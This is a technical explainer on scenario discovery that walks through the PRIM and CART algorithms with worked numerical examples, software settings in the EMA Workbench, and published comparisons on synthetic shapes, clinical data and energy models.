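Very few studies have tested the results of scenario discovery on the people meant to use them. Parker and colleagues ran two experiments and interviewed experts. Users preferred results that gained accuracy and simplicity by combining inputs into new, rotated axes, but mainly when the combined inputs were conceptually similar. You can't tell whether they are similar by counting the axes. The experts found traditional, qualitative scenarios easier to understand and most useful for scoping a problem. They thought the quantitative ones contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding trade-offs and choosing among them. These findings are about what people prefer and find useful, which may not match how accurately they read a box.

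In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. Some worked with scenarios and others with forecasts. Those with scenarios chose robust strategies more often and paid more attention to bad cases, according to Lempert's *Scenarios Emergent!* (2017). The comparison supports using scenarios in general, but it doesn't show how many conditions a scenario can have before readers lose track.

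Research on machine learning comes closer to that question. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave people sets of if-then rules about the food or medicine that suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and analysed the 52 to 70 in each who met their criteria, including passing practice questions. Defining new concepts slowed people by up to about 20 seconds, and lengthening the rule sets by about 10. Repeating the same inputs across rules had no significant effect. People also took longer when a recurring combination of conditions had its own name than when the rules spelled it out each time. This may matter for scenario discovery, where analysts like to give boxes names such as "thirsty boom".

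None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues suggest that this was because they told participants to put accuracy first, so the difficulty showed up in response times instead. However, people were less accurate when asked whether changing one fact would change the answer than when asked to apply the rules directly. A water board would ask this kind of what-if question, for example whether the plan would still fail if growth dropped to 0.45. The study lengthened the rule sets and the "then" part of each rule, but not the list of conditions, so it did not directly test the number of restricted dimensions.

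Crowd experiments in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) cast doubt on the assumption that people always favour short rules. Participants chose the more plausible rule from each pair. Shorter rules had no advantage, and on two of the datasets people clearly preferred longer ones. Plausible is not the same as easy to understand, but the result suggests a risk that a box padded with meaningless conditions may convince readers more than a short one without them. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) lists five features that make rules complex, including the number of inputs, the number of rules and the overlap between rules, and notes that no one has fully investigated how these features affect understanding.

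An agency can test how interpretable a candidate box is by showing it to a few board members, along with several invented futures, and asking which futures fall inside the box and what single change would move each of those out. If most of the members answer correctly for C but not for B, that is a better reason to drop the extra condition than any count of dimensions.

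## Running PRIM step by step

PRIM starts with a box that contains every run and trims thin slices off its edges until a small, dense box is left. Friedman and Fisher introduced it in *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* (1999) as a general data analysis tool for finding regions where an output is much larger or smaller than its overall average, and for describing them with simple rules about the inputs. In scenario discovery the output is the label, which is 1 for a case of interest and 0 for any other run, so the average label in a box is the box's density. This is why PRIM software often prints density as "mean".

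The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Start with a box that contains all the runs.
2. At each end of each input, mark off a candidate slice that holds a fixed fraction of the runs now in the box. This fraction is the *peel fraction*, usually written α. Nine continuous inputs give 18 candidates.
3. Score every candidate with an *objective function*, and remove the slice with the best score. In the simplest version, the score is the density of the box that would remain.
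4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until another removal would take the box below a *minimum mass*, often 5% of all runs. This stage is *peeling*, and the series of ever smaller boxes it produces is the *peeling trajectory*.
5. Try adding slices back along each edge of the box, and keep those that improve it. This is *pasting*.
6. Choose one box from the trajectory by weighing coverage, density and the number of restricted dimensions.
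7. Remove the runs in the chosen box from the data and search the rest in the same way. This is *covering*, and it continues until no worthwhile box turns up.

The analyst carries out step 6, and software does the rest. The order of steps 5 and 6 varies. In Uncertain Futures, an online guide to such methods, the analyst picks a box from the trajectory and then expands it by pasting. The EMA Workbench pastes as soon as peeling ends, and the analyst then chooses from a trajectory that includes both stages.

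### One peel by hand

Suppose the water agency has 100 runs and its plan fails in 30 of them. The only inputs are demand growth and water-use efficiency, and the peel fraction is 0.1. This gives four candidate slices of ten runs each.

| Candidate slice | Failures in the slice | Failures left | Density of the remaining 90 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest growth | 0 | 30 | 33.3% |
| Highest efficiency | 2 | 28 | 31.1% |
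| Lowest efficiency | 4 | 26 | 28.9% |
| Highest growth | 5 | 25 | 27.8% |

PRIM removes the ten runs with the lowest growth. The lower limit on growth moves from 0 to about 0.1, density rises from 30% to 33.3%, and coverage stays at 100%. Removing a slice with exactly three failures would have left density unchanged, because the slice's own density would also be 30%.

The box now holds 90 runs, so each new slice has nine. PRIM recounts every slice, since some of the runs it removed may also have belonged to the high-efficiency or low-efficiency slice. Suppose the new lowest-growth slice holds one failure and the highest-efficiency slice holds two. Removing the growth slice would leave 29 failures in 81 runs, or 35.8%, while removing the efficiency slice would leave 34.6%. PRIM therefore removes the growth slice, and coverage falls to 96.7%. After a few more peels, the low-growth slices contain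 more failures than the high-efficiency ones, and PRIM starts trimming efficiency instead.

### Patience and the peel fraction

PRIM is "patient" because each decision removes only a little data. A decision tree that halves its data at every split has about 6% left after four splits, so a poor early split affects everything below it. *Cross-validation and Peeling Strategies for Survival Bump Hunting using Recursive Peeling Methods* (Dazard, Choe and colleagues, 2015) suggests that this patience may help peeling learn more efficiently from the data.

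After *L* peels, a share of about (1 − α)^*L* of the runs remains. *L* therefore satisfies the following equation, which *Unsupervised Bump Hunting Using Principal Components* (2014) gives for a minimum mass of β:

(1 − α)^*L* = β

For a minimum mass of 5%, *L* is 58.4 at a peel fraction of 0.05 and 28.4 at 0.1, so PRIM takes about 59 or 29 peels, respectively, to get down to 5% of the runs.

Kwakkel calls PRIM a "lenient hill climber" on density because it takes the best next step without checking whether a worse peel now would lead to a better box later. Its small, patient steps limit the damage from a bad choice, because many peels remain in which to trim other inputs.

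A large peel fraction makes the edges of the box less precise. Suppose the plan fails only when growth is above 0.5, the runs are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and PRIM trims only the low end of growth. At a fraction of 0.1, the lower limit moves to 0.10, 0.19, 0.27 and so on, then jumps from 0.47 to 0.52. The analyst has to choose between a box that includes some successes and one that leaves out some failures. At a fraction of 0.05, the limits nearest 0.5 are 0.49 and 0.51. The smaller fraction also gives the analyst about twice as many boxes to choose from.

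With a small fraction, each slice holds few runs, so chance has more influence on which slice looks best. Suppose a box is down to 100 runs, half of them failures, and seven of the nine inputs have no effect on the outcome. At a fraction of 0.05, each slice holds five runs, and the chance that a given slice on an irrelevant input has no failures is 0.5^5, or about 3%. Those seven inputs have 14 ends, so the chance that at least one of them has a slice without failures is about 36%. PRIM would remove that slice before one that held a single failure at a real edge of the failure region. With slices of ten runs, that chance falls to about 1%. Torres Lahoz and colleagues warn that the small fractions analysts generally prefer can cut off the ends of inputs that should have kept their full range.

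Most analysts use a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1. *Machine learning approaches to identify thresholds in a heat-health warning system context* (2021) uses 0.05, citing three earlier studies in which it performed well. Bryant and Lempert used 0.1 in their renewable energy study, with an ensemble of 882 runs. When a box in that ensemble is near a minimum mass of 5%, a slice holds four or five runs at a fraction of 0.1 and only two or three at 0.05. In an ensemble of 10,000 runs, a slice at that point holds about 25 runs even at 0.05. Running the search with both fractions takes little effort and shows which conditions appear each time.

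The heat study also limited the direction of the peels. It aimed to find temperatures above which health risks rise, so PRIM could raise the lower limit of each indicator but never reduce the upper one. The water agency could do the same for demand growth if it knew that faster growth never helps the plan. This restriction rules out some meaningless cuts, but it would also hide evidence that the assumption was wrong.

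### Setting the minimum mass

The minimum mass prevents PRIM from finishing with a tiny box that is dense only by luck. It also limits how dense a box can become when the outcome is rare. If the plan fails in 2% of runs, a box with 5% of the runs cannot have a density above 40%, even if it contains every failure. Lowering the minimum to 1% removes that limit, but in an ensemble of 1,000 runs the smallest allowed box would hold only ten runs.

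Some analysts set a very low minimum mass and use another criterion to decide where to stop. The heat study let boxes shrink to five heat-wave days, then chose among them using a separate score based on both the risk in the box and the share of days left. In scenario discovery, the analyst can also set a low minimum and ignore the last few boxes on the trajectory. Lowering the minimum mass extends the trajectory without changing the earlier peels, because the objective function doesn't use the minimum.

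### Pasting and covering

Pasting corrects cuts that made sense early in the search but no longer do. Suppose PRIM trimmed the lowest-efficiency runs while the box still contained many low-growth runs in which the plan succeeded. Once PRIM has removed the low-growth runs, most of the higher-growth runs just below the efficiency limit may be failures, and pasting can return them to the box.

Suppose the last box has 50 runs, 40 of them failures, for a density of 80%. A slice of five runs just below its lower efficiency limit contains five failures. Adding it gives 45 failures in 55 runs, or 81.8%, so PRIM pastes it back. A slice of five runs just above the upper efficiency limit contains three failures. Adding this slice to the original 50-run box would reduce density to 78.2%, so PRIM leaves it out, even though it would raise coverage. PRIM pastes a slice only if it raises density, which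 requires the slice to be denser than the box. An analyst willing to accept slightly lower density for more coverage therefore has to choose an earlier box or drop a condition by hand.

Implementations differ in how many runs they add to the box in each pasting step. *Unsupervised Bump Hunting Using Principal Components* adds a fraction of the runs in the current box, while *Subgroup Discovery with the Cox Model* (2025) adds a fraction of the original data. If the box holds 45 of 882 runs and the fraction is 0.05, the first definition adds about two runs and the second adds 44, nearly doubling the box. Duong's R package *prim* makes pasting optional and has a default paste fraction of 0.01, compared with 0.05 for peeling.

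PRIM finds more than one box by covering. The standard version deletes all the runs in the chosen box, both failures and successes, before the next search. The EMA Workbench also offers a rule that Guivarch and co-authors proposed in 2016, which keeps those runs but relabels them all as not of interest. The difference matters when a second box would overlap the first. Deleted runs don't affect the second box's density, but relabeled runs lower it, so under the 2016 rule the search tends to avoid the overlap.

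### Choosing an objective function

The original rule is to remove the slice that leaves the densest box. It works well when all the slices are about the same size, as with continuous inputs. Categorical and integer inputs can produce much larger slices. A categorical input has no order, so PRIM considers removing each category in turn, and one of three categories may contain a third of the runs. For an integer input, PRIM trims from the top or bottom but has to keep runs with the same value together.

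Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tested the original rule against two that Friedman and Fisher had suggested, which the EMA Workbench calls "lenient 1" and "lenient 2". Let the box have *n* runs and density *d*, and let the slice have *k* runs and density *s*. Removing the slice raises the density of the box by:

gain = (*d* − *s*) × *k* / (*n* − *k*)

Lenient 1 divides this gain by the number of runs removed. Lenient 2 also multiplies the result by the number of runs left. With some cancelling, the three rules differ only in how they treat the size of the slice:

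| Rule | Calculation | Simplified score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | gain | (*d* − *s*) × *k* / (*n* − *k*) |
| Lenient 1 | gain / *k* | (*d* − *s*) / (*n* − *k*) |
| Lenient 2 | gain × (*n* − *k*) / *k* | *d* − *s* |

Lenient 2 removes the slice with the lowest density, whatever its size. Lenient 1 slightly favours larger slices, and the original rule strongly favours them. If all slices are the same size, all three rules choose the same slice.

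Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen illustrate the problem with 110 runs, 30 of them of interest, and two inputs. One input has the categories *a*, *b* and *c*, and the other is continuous. The original rule removes a whole category, including five cases of interest, while both lenient rules trim the continuous input. Suppose that the category has 40 runs, and that the continuous slice has 11 runs and no cases of interest. The scores would then be:

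| | Remove the category | Trim the continuous input |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the remaining box | **35.7%** | 30.3% |
| Gain in density, in percentage points | **8.4** | 3.0 |
| Lenient 1 (points per run removed) | 0.21 | **0.28** |
| Lenient 2 (*d* − *s*, in points) | 14.8 | **27.3** |

Removing the category produces the larger gain only because it is a larger slice. It also lowers coverage by a sixth, while removing the continuous slice leaves coverage unchanged.

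They then compared the rules on three sets of simulation results. On the renewable-energy data, where all nine inputs are continuous, the original rule and lenient 1 gave the same results for most of the trajectory, until density reached 100%. Lenient 1 then stopped, because no slice could raise density further, while the original rule went on removing cases of interest. On the 286 runs behind the five climate pathways, where each input has two or three settings, the differences were minor. All the slices in those data are large, so the original rule is less likely to favour one input over another. For SSP1, however, lenient 1 found a box with coverage just below 60% and density just below 80%. The nearest box from the original rule had about ten points less coverage, with a much smaller gain in density.

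The differences were largest for the model of the European energy system, which had 20,000 runs and 46 inputs of all three types. Some of its categorical inputs have only two settings, so removing one setting removes about half the runs. Under the original rule, PRIM removes a slice with 5% of the runs instead of one with half of them only if the smaller slice's density is at least 19 times as far below the box's density as the larger slice's is. The problem is much smaller for the year of a nuclear power ban, an integer from 2013 to 2050, because each year accounts for less than 3% of the runs.

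The original rule mostly removed categories, and its trajectory had few boxes, with wide gaps in coverage between them. Both lenient rules gave better combinations of coverage and density, and neither was clearly better than the other. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen recommend a lenient rule as the default, and the EMA Workbench uses lenient 1. The choice can matter a great deal with mixed inputs but hardly matters when all inputs are continuous.

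### A full run on the renewable-energy data

*Impacts on U.S. Energy Expenditures and Greenhouse-Gas Emissions* (Toman, Griffin and Lempert, 2008) estimated how the 25% renewable-energy target for 2025 would affect US consumers' energy spending and US carbon dioxide emissions. According to RAND, which published the study, the country could meet the target with a limited effect on energy spending only if renewable technology and biomass production made significant progress. Bryant and Lempert used the study's simulation model to find the conditions under which the policy would be unacceptably expensive. They varied nine inputs over 882 runs, and the policy was too expensive in 89 of them.

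The EMA Workbench tutorial repeats their analysis with a peel fraction of 0.1. At the first peel, PRIM compares 18 slices of about 88 runs each. Removing even a slice with no expensive runs would raise density only from 10.1% to 11.2%. The gains add up over successive peels because the expensive runs are concentrated at one end of an input, the elasticity of transport demand, which measures how much people cut their fuel use when prices rise. At an elasticity of −0.8, a 10% price rise reduces demand by about 8%, and at −0.2 by about 2%. Only one of the 528 runs with an elasticity below −0.439 is too expensive. Removing those runs would raise density to 25% and lose only that one case of interest.

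The trajectory ends at box A from the earlier comparison of four boxes. Every run in it is too expensive, but it covers only half of the expensive runs and has six conditions. The tutorial follows Bryant and Lempert in choosing an earlier box, number 21 on the trajectory, which is box B in that comparison. Its limits are:

| Input | Range sampled | Range in box 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of low-cost biomass (million tons) | 450 to 1,000 | 450 to 756 |
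| Elasticity of transport demand | −0.8 to −0.2 | −0.42 to −0.20 |
| Backstop price of biomass ($ per ton) | 90 to 200 | 150 to 200 |
| Biofuel production cost ($ per unit) | 67 to 134 | 73 to 134 |
| Biofuel yield (gallons per ton) | 80 to 100 | All |
| Electricity co-product (kWh per gallon) | 0 to 2 | All |
| Feedstock supply distribution | 0 to 1 | All |
| Elasticity of oil supply | 0.2 to 0.6 | All |
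| Shift in the oil supply curve | −10% to 10% | All |

The policy is likely to be too expensive when cheap biomass is scarce, further biomass costs more than $150 a ton, and drivers hardly respond to higher fuel prices. The condition on production cost adds little, because it excludes only the cheapest 8% of the range. The tutorial drops it after a significance test, leaving box C with the other three conditions.

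Between box 21 and the final box, PRIM removes 42 runs, including 22 of the too-expensive runs the analyst was looking for. Density rises by 23 points, coverage falls by 25, and the box gains two conditions. Each slice removed at this stage contains fewer than ten runs, so the late conditions are the most likely to reflect chance. PRIM continues because its objective function does not include coverage or simplicity. An analyst who needed conditions that almost guaranteed high costs might still choose the final box, but most users would find box 21 more useful.

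To choose a box, analysts usually plot the trajectory with coverage on one axis and density on the other. The whole ensemble is at one end, with 100% coverage and a density equal to the base rate, and the final box is at the other. The EMA Workbench colours each point by its number of restricted dimensions, so analysts can easily see where increasing density starts to require more conditions. If no box is simple enough, another workbench function reruns PRIM on small subsets of the inputs. This can find boxes with two or three conditions that the main trajectory does not include.

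### The second search and the "threshold" setting

After choosing the three-condition box, the tutorial removes the 95 runs inside it and searches again. Of the remaining 787 runs, 21 are expensive, a base rate of 2.7%. The best box in this search scores 0.354, below a threshold of 0.8, and the search returns a "dump box" containing all the remaining runs. The tutorial calls both the score and the threshold coverage, and concludes that there is no second box.

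Both figures are densities. The EMA Workbench reference for version 2.5.3 defines "threshold" as the minimum density for the last box on the trajectory. The score must also be a density because it is exactly 17/48, and no whole number of cases out of 21 or 89 gives that fraction. The rejected box therefore had 48 runs, 17 of them too expensive. It covered 81% of the remaining expensive runs, at about 13 times their base rate.

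No second box could have passed. The default minimum mass of 5% required a box to contain at least 40 runs, and only 21 expensive runs remained, so its density could not exceed 53%. Together, the first box and the rejected one would have covered 85 of the 89 expensive runs (96%) with a density of 59%. The second box may not be worth reporting, since it rests on only 17 expensive runs and would add more conditions to the scenario description, but the analyst should see it before deciding.

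The threshold applies to density, so someone who sets it to 0.8 to ask for 80% coverage will reject every search that ends with a density below 80%, which is especially likely when the outcome is rare. It is safer to set a low threshold, look at the whole trajectory and apply any minimum for coverage by hand. The results table can also mislead, because it lists the dump box as "box 2" with a coverage of 24%. Its density of 2.7% and lack of restricted dimensions show that it is the remaining data.

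The third argument of the PRIM function is the threshold in version 2.5.3 but the objective function in the latest version, so analysts who copy older code should pass each setting by name.

### Software

Ter Horst and colleagues describe the Python-based EMA Workbench as the most widely used implementation of PRIM for scenario discovery. David Hadka's standalone Python package contains the same algorithm without the rest of the workbench. Both descend from sdtoolkit, which Bryant developed because existing PRIM software gave no information on coverage and was not interactive enough. It added a trade-off curve, plots of the restricted ranges and tests of whether a box is reproducible. Sdtoolkit did not support categorical inputs when Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen compared the software in 2016, so the workbench is the better choice for mixed data.

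Duong's *prim* package is meant for general data analysis. It can look for regions of unusually high and low output in the same search, but it lacks the interactive plots that help an analyst choose a box. As in the workbench, its threshold applies to the average output in a box, which is the density when the labels are 0 and 1.

Different packages can give slightly different boxes from the same data. The tutorial's limits differ a little from those Bryant and Lempert published because the workbench uses another objective function and handles ties between slices differently, but the overall conclusions are the same. Reproducing a box requires knowing the package and version, the objective function, the peel and paste fractions, the minimum mass, and which box on the trajectory the analyst chose.

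## Running CART and choosing between it and PRIM

CART works from the same table of runs and labels as PRIM. It cuts the whole input space in two, then cuts each part again, until the runs within most parts share a label, whereas PRIM trims a single box. Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone introduced CART in their 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees*. It can build classification trees, which predict a label, or regression trees, which predict a number. Scenario discovery normally uses classification trees because its runs carry labels.

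### Choosing a split

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Put all the runs in one group, the *root* of the tree.
2. For every input, sort the runs by value and consider a cut midway between each pair of neighbouring values.
3. Score each cut by how mixed the labels would be in the two groups it creates, and make the cut that leaves them least mixed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 inside each new group until a stopping rule applies.

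With 882 runs and nine continuous inputs, CART compares up to 7,929 cuts at the root, while PRIM compares only 18 slices at its first peel.

The usual score is the *Gini impurity*. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen give the general formula, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each label. If there are two labels and a share *p* of the runs are cases of interest, it becomes:

G = 1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

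Gini impurity is the chance that two runs drawn at random from a group, with replacement, have different labels. It is 0 when all the labels match and highest, at 0.5, when half the runs are cases of interest.

Take the water agency's 100 runs, 30 of them failures. Their impurity is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. A cut at a demand growth of 0.6 puts 40 runs with 26 failures on one side and 60 runs with 4 failures on the other. The high-growth group has an impurity of 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.455, and the low-growth group has 2 × 0.067 × 0.933 = 0.124. Weighting each group by its share of the runs gives:

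0.4 × 0.455 + 0.6 × 0.124 = 0.257

The cut therefore reduces impurity by 0.163. PRIM's first peel of these runs removed the ten with the lowest growth, none of which were failures. As a CART split, the peel would leave an impurity of 0.9 × 0.444, or 0.40, a reduction of only 0.02. CART makes the larger cut, which raises the density of failures on the high-growth side to 65% in one step but loses four of the 30 failures. The peel raised density only to 33.3% but lost no failures.

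The high-growth group is more mixed than the full set of runs, because its 65% is closer to half than the full set's 30%. CART still splits there because the low-growth group is nearly pure. Isolating successes improves the Gini score as much as isolating failures does, whereas PRIM's objective function depends only on the density of the current box.

Next, CART searches each group separately. Suppose the best cut among the 40 high-growth runs is at an efficiency of 0.4, with 22 failures in the 24 runs below it and four in the 16 above. If CART stops there, the tree has three *leaves*, or final groups. The analyst can read a leaf as a box by collecting the conditions on the path from the root to that leaf. The leaf with 22 failures is "growth above 0.6 and efficiency below 0.4", with a density of 92% and a coverage of 73%.

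### Stopping and pruning

Without a stopping rule, CART would keep splitting until every leaf was pure, and many leaves would hold only a few runs. Analysts can limit the tree's depth, require each leaf to hold a minimum share of the runs, or stop splitting a group once it is pure enough. A minimum leaf size resembles PRIM's minimum mass, except that it applies to the safe leaves too.

The alternative is to grow a large tree and then *prune* it by removing the splits that contribute least. The standard method adds a charge *c* for each leaf to the share of runs that the tree misclassifies, and keeps the tree with the lowest total:

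cost = share misclassified + *c* × number of leaves

A leaf normally takes the label that most of its runs have. The agency's three-leaf tree misclassifies ten runs: two successes in the failure leaf and four failures in each of the two success leaves. The table shows how the best tree shrinks as the penalty per leaf rises.

| Tree | Leaves | Misclassified | Best when *c* is | Coverage of densest leaf | Density of densest leaf |
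|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both splits | 3 | 10% | below 0.08 | 73% | 92% |
| Growth split only | 2 | 18% | 0.08 to 0.12 | 87% | 65% |
| No split | 1 | 30% | above 0.12 | 100% | 30% |

Analysts usually set the complexity penalty by cross-validation. They divide the runs into, say, ten parts, grow and prune trees on nine, measure the error on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. They can choose the tree with the lowest average error or, under the more cautious *one-standard-error rule*, the smallest tree whose error is within one standard error of the lowest.

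This procedure aims to classify runs accurately, which is a poor goal when the outcome is rare. If the plan fails in 2% of runs, a tree with no splits is already 98% accurate. A leaf where 40% of the runs fail has 20 times the overall failure rate, yet CART would label it a success because most of its runs succeed. Pruning by misclassification might then remove the split that created it. In scenario discovery, the analyst should check the density of every leaf (the share of its runs that fail) and choose a threshold, rather than accept the default of one half.

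### One region or the whole space

Every run falls in exactly one leaf, so a tree describes the safe parts of the input space as well as the dangerous ones. The agency's board could learn from the same tree that the plan succeeds in 93% of runs with growth below 0.6. CART can also find several separate regions in one pass and handle more than two labels directly, while PRIM needs a new search for each region or label.

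The drawback is that CART uses up its data quickly. After the growth cut, the search for an efficiency limit can use only 40 runs, and no later step can change that cut. Kwakkel calls CART greedy, in contrast to PRIM's more lenient search.

Neither CART nor PRIM works well when two inputs matter only in combination. For example, the agency's reservoir might flood if it starts full in a wet year and run short if it starts low in a dry year, and the analyst might count both as failures. On a plot of rainfall against starting level, each from 0 to 1, failures would fill the top-right and bottom-left quarters. Any cut on either input alone would leave 50% failures on both sides, so no CART split would lower the impurity from 0.5 and no PRIM peel would raise the density from 50%.

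In a real ensemble the counts differ slightly by chance, so each algorithm makes a meaningless first cut. If eight other inputs have no effect, that cut will probably fall on one of them. The pattern appears only after a cut on rainfall or starting level. Once PRIM has removed the driest tenth of the runs, for example, failures make up 44% of the runs with the lowest starting levels and 56% of those with the highest. PRIM then trims the low levels and moves towards the flood corner. Each wasted peel removes 5% or 10% of the runs in the box, while a wasted split can leave a branch of the tree with half its runs or fewer. If the analyst has set CART to stop when no split helps enough, it may return a tree with no splits. Growing the full tree before pruning lowers that risk.

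### Tests on shapes with known answers

To compare the algorithms, researchers often replace the simulation model with a geometric shape, so that they know which region the search should find. Lempert, Bryant and Bankes used four arrangements of barrels in their 2008 comparison, in versions with three and ten inputs. Van Droffelaar gives the equations and explains the difficulty each shape presents. With every input running from −0.5 to 0.5, the upright barrel is the set of points where:

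16*x*₁² + 16*x*₂² + *x*₃² < 1

The barrel runs the full length of the third input, so a good box should restrict only the other two. The barrel fills about 18% of the space, and the smallest box around it fills 25% because a square box around a round barrel includes the corners. Even a perfect search therefore reaches a density of only 72% at full coverage.

The other three arrangements are harder. A tilted barrel does not line up with the edges of any box. Two crossed barrels look like two regions but need three boxes, because removing the first barrel leaves a gap in the middle of the second. With two disjoint barrels, PRIM may draw one box around both. CART also has trouble with them, because its splitting rule does not favor the cut a person would make first, midway between the barrels. Each half would have a density of about 20%, the same as the whole space, so the cut would not reduce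 impurity.

According to Ter Horst's *Thinking Outside the Box* (2025), Lempert, Bryant and Bankes found that CART did about as well as PRIM on simple problems with few inputs but less well with more inputs. CART also tended to produce many small boxes, which the analyst then had to merge into usable scenarios.

A larger simulation study suggests that sample size and the position of the region are important factors. Ott and Hapfelmeier (2017), in *Nonparametric Subgroup Identification by PRIM and CART*, created datasets of 250, 500 and 1,000 observations with six inputs, only two of which mattered. The outcome was random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a higher mean inside one or two hidden boxes. They varied the size and position of the boxes and the strength of the effect, repeated each setting 250 times, and measured performance on 10,000 new observations.

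PRIM did better than CART when the hidden box was small and in the middle of the input space. With 250 observations, a box holding 5% of them and an effect of two standard deviations, a PRIM search for a fixed minimum average reported a subgroup in 90% of trials, compared with 20% for a pruned tree. With 500 observations, the figures were 100% and 58%. CART was generally better at recovering a single box with 20% or 40% of the data, except when the effect was weak. It also did better when a small box was at the edge of the input space, where it needs fewer cuts to separate the box.

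With two hidden boxes in the middle, CART did worse as the boxes grew. Ott and Hapfelmeier suggest this may be the checkerboard problem, in which no first split is useful. Moving the boxes to the margin clearly improved CART's results, as did adding data.

These results favour PRIM somewhat, because one version was given the true size of the hidden boxes. But the other used the same minimum average for every dataset, which is probably worse than a careful analyst would do. The settings were also harsher than most simulation ensembles. A 5% box in 250 observations holds only about 12 observations, and many simulation models have no random noise. An agency with 20 failures should take CART's losses on small samples seriously, but one with 1,000 failures in 5,000 runs has less reason to worry about them.

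### Tests on clinical data

Ott and Hapfelmeier also applied both algorithms to medical records of 768 women of Pima heritage, 268 of whom had tested positive for diabetes. They pruned the CART tree by the one-standard-error rule. Its densest leaf held the women with blood glucose above 158 and a body mass index above 30. For PRIM, they chose the largest box in which at least 80% of the women tested positive. The table compares that box with the three groups on the path to the tree's densest leaf, with coverage calculated from the published counts.

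| Group | Women | Density | Coverage | Restricted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CART, glucose above 128 | 283 | 61% | 65% | 1 |
| CART, and body mass index above 30 | 208 | 72% | 56% | 2 |
| CART, and glucose above 158 | 92 | 87% | 30% | 2 |
| PRIM box | 140 | 80% | 42% | 5 |

The PRIM box falls between CART's last two groups on both coverage and density, but it also restricts age, insulin and skinfold thickness. Three more PRIM boxes, each with a density above 80%, contained another 95 women. For this table, PRIM had the advantage of a much wider search, which tried peel fractions from 0.01 to 0.5 on the original data and ten resampled copies. Since the densities come from the same women used in the search, some of PRIM's extra conditions may fit only this sample. A doctor who wanted a simple screening rule would have good reason to prefer the tree's two conditions.

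In *PRIM versus CART in subgroup discovery: when patience is harmful*, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2010) found that PRIM generally did worse than CART on a large clinical database and missed an important subgroup. The cause was ordinal inputs, such as clinical scores with a few possible values. Many patients shared a value, so PRIM could restrict such a score only by removing a large block of patients at once, and that removal often scored poorly on PRIM's criterion for choosing what to remove.

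This can happen with the lenient objective functions. Suppose a box has 1,000 runs and 300 failures. The lowest level of a five-level input holds 400 runs with 60 failures, and a slice on a continuous input holds 50 runs with two failures. Both lenient rules remove the small slice, because its density is 4%, compared with 15% for the level and 30% for the box. CART would instead split off the whole level, because that reduces impurity about four times as much. PRIM can still remove the level later, but if it keeps removing small slices first, the box may reach its minimum mass before then.

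Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen had the opposite problem with the European energy model, where the original rule removed large blocks too readily. An ensemble with important discrete inputs therefore needs a PRIM search under both types of rule, or a tree as a check.

### Slanted shapes and noisy edges

Ter Horst and colleagues ran the most recent comparison, which included an *oblique* decision tree. At each split, an ordinary tree compares one input with a threshold, while an oblique tree can compare a weighted sum of several inputs, so its cuts can run at any angle. In principle, four such cuts could enclose a tilted rectangle exactly.

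They tested PRIM, CART and the oblique algorithm HHCART(D) on two shapes with two inputs each, a rectangle rotated by 45 degrees and a barbell (two discs with a bar between them). Each dataset had 10,000 points from a Latin hypercube sample. To imitate the blurred edges of real models, they relabelled some points outside each shape as cases of interest, with a probability that fell exponentially with distance from the edge.

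At each split, HHCART(D) finds the direction in which the cases of interest are most spread out, and does the same for the other runs. It then reflects the data so that one of these directions lines up with an axis. It finds the best ordinary split of the reflected data, which becomes a slanted cut in the original data. Finally, it compares this cut with the best ordinary split of the original data and keeps whichever reduces impurity more.

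For PRIM, they used a peel fraction and minimum mass of 5% and picked the boxes by hand from the trajectories. They set CART's minimum leaf size to 10% of the points for the rectangle and 7% for the barbell. The last column of the table shows the total number of missed cases and false alarms per 100 cases of interest, calculated from the coverage and density.

| Shape | Algorithm | Regions | Coverage | Density | Errors per 100 cases |
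|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% | 41 |
| Rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% | 41 |
| Rectangle | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% | 35 |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% | 37 |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% | 32 |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 1 | 88% | 79% | 35 |

On the barbell, PRIM put one box on each disc and left out the bar, because no box there was both large and dense enough. CART's four boxes took in parts of the bar. HHCART(D) enclosed the whole barbell in one region with four slanted edges, which included much of the noisy area beside the bar. With six levels instead of four, the HHCART(D) tree reached 83% on both measures but split the region into three parts with seven slanted conditions.

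HHCART(D) had the best combined figures on the rectangle, but it failed to find the four lines that enclose it. Ter Horst and colleagues give two reasons. Like CART, HHCART(D) chooses each cut without accounting for how later cuts will combine with it. It also tries only a few directions, so it cannot find an edge that runs in any other direction.

HHCART(D) did no better on a model of the European Union's energy transition, where Ter Horst found that its complicated rules amounted to simple limits on one input. This is a strong reason not to use HHCART(D), but a weaker reason to reject oblique trees in general, because all six oblique-tree algorithms tested in the thesis build the tree one greedy split at a time. The thesis recommends trying methods that optimise the whole tree or limit the number of inputs in each cut.

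### How much choice a tree offers

Ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the algorithm of choice because CART gives more fragmented results and a "single, fixed outcome", while PRIM lets the analyst choose from a range of boxes. Their figures support this conclusion less firmly than their argument suggests.

PRIM's scores depend on that manual choice, made by people who could see the trade-off curve and knew what shape they were looking for. Even so, PRIM made about as many errors as CART on the rectangle and more on the barbell. An analyst who cares more about false alarms than missed cases would still choose PRIM's barbell boxes, but PRIM's main advantage here is that it produced fewer regions. Both shapes had only two inputs, so the comparison doesn't test how either algorithm handles a dozen irrelevant ones.

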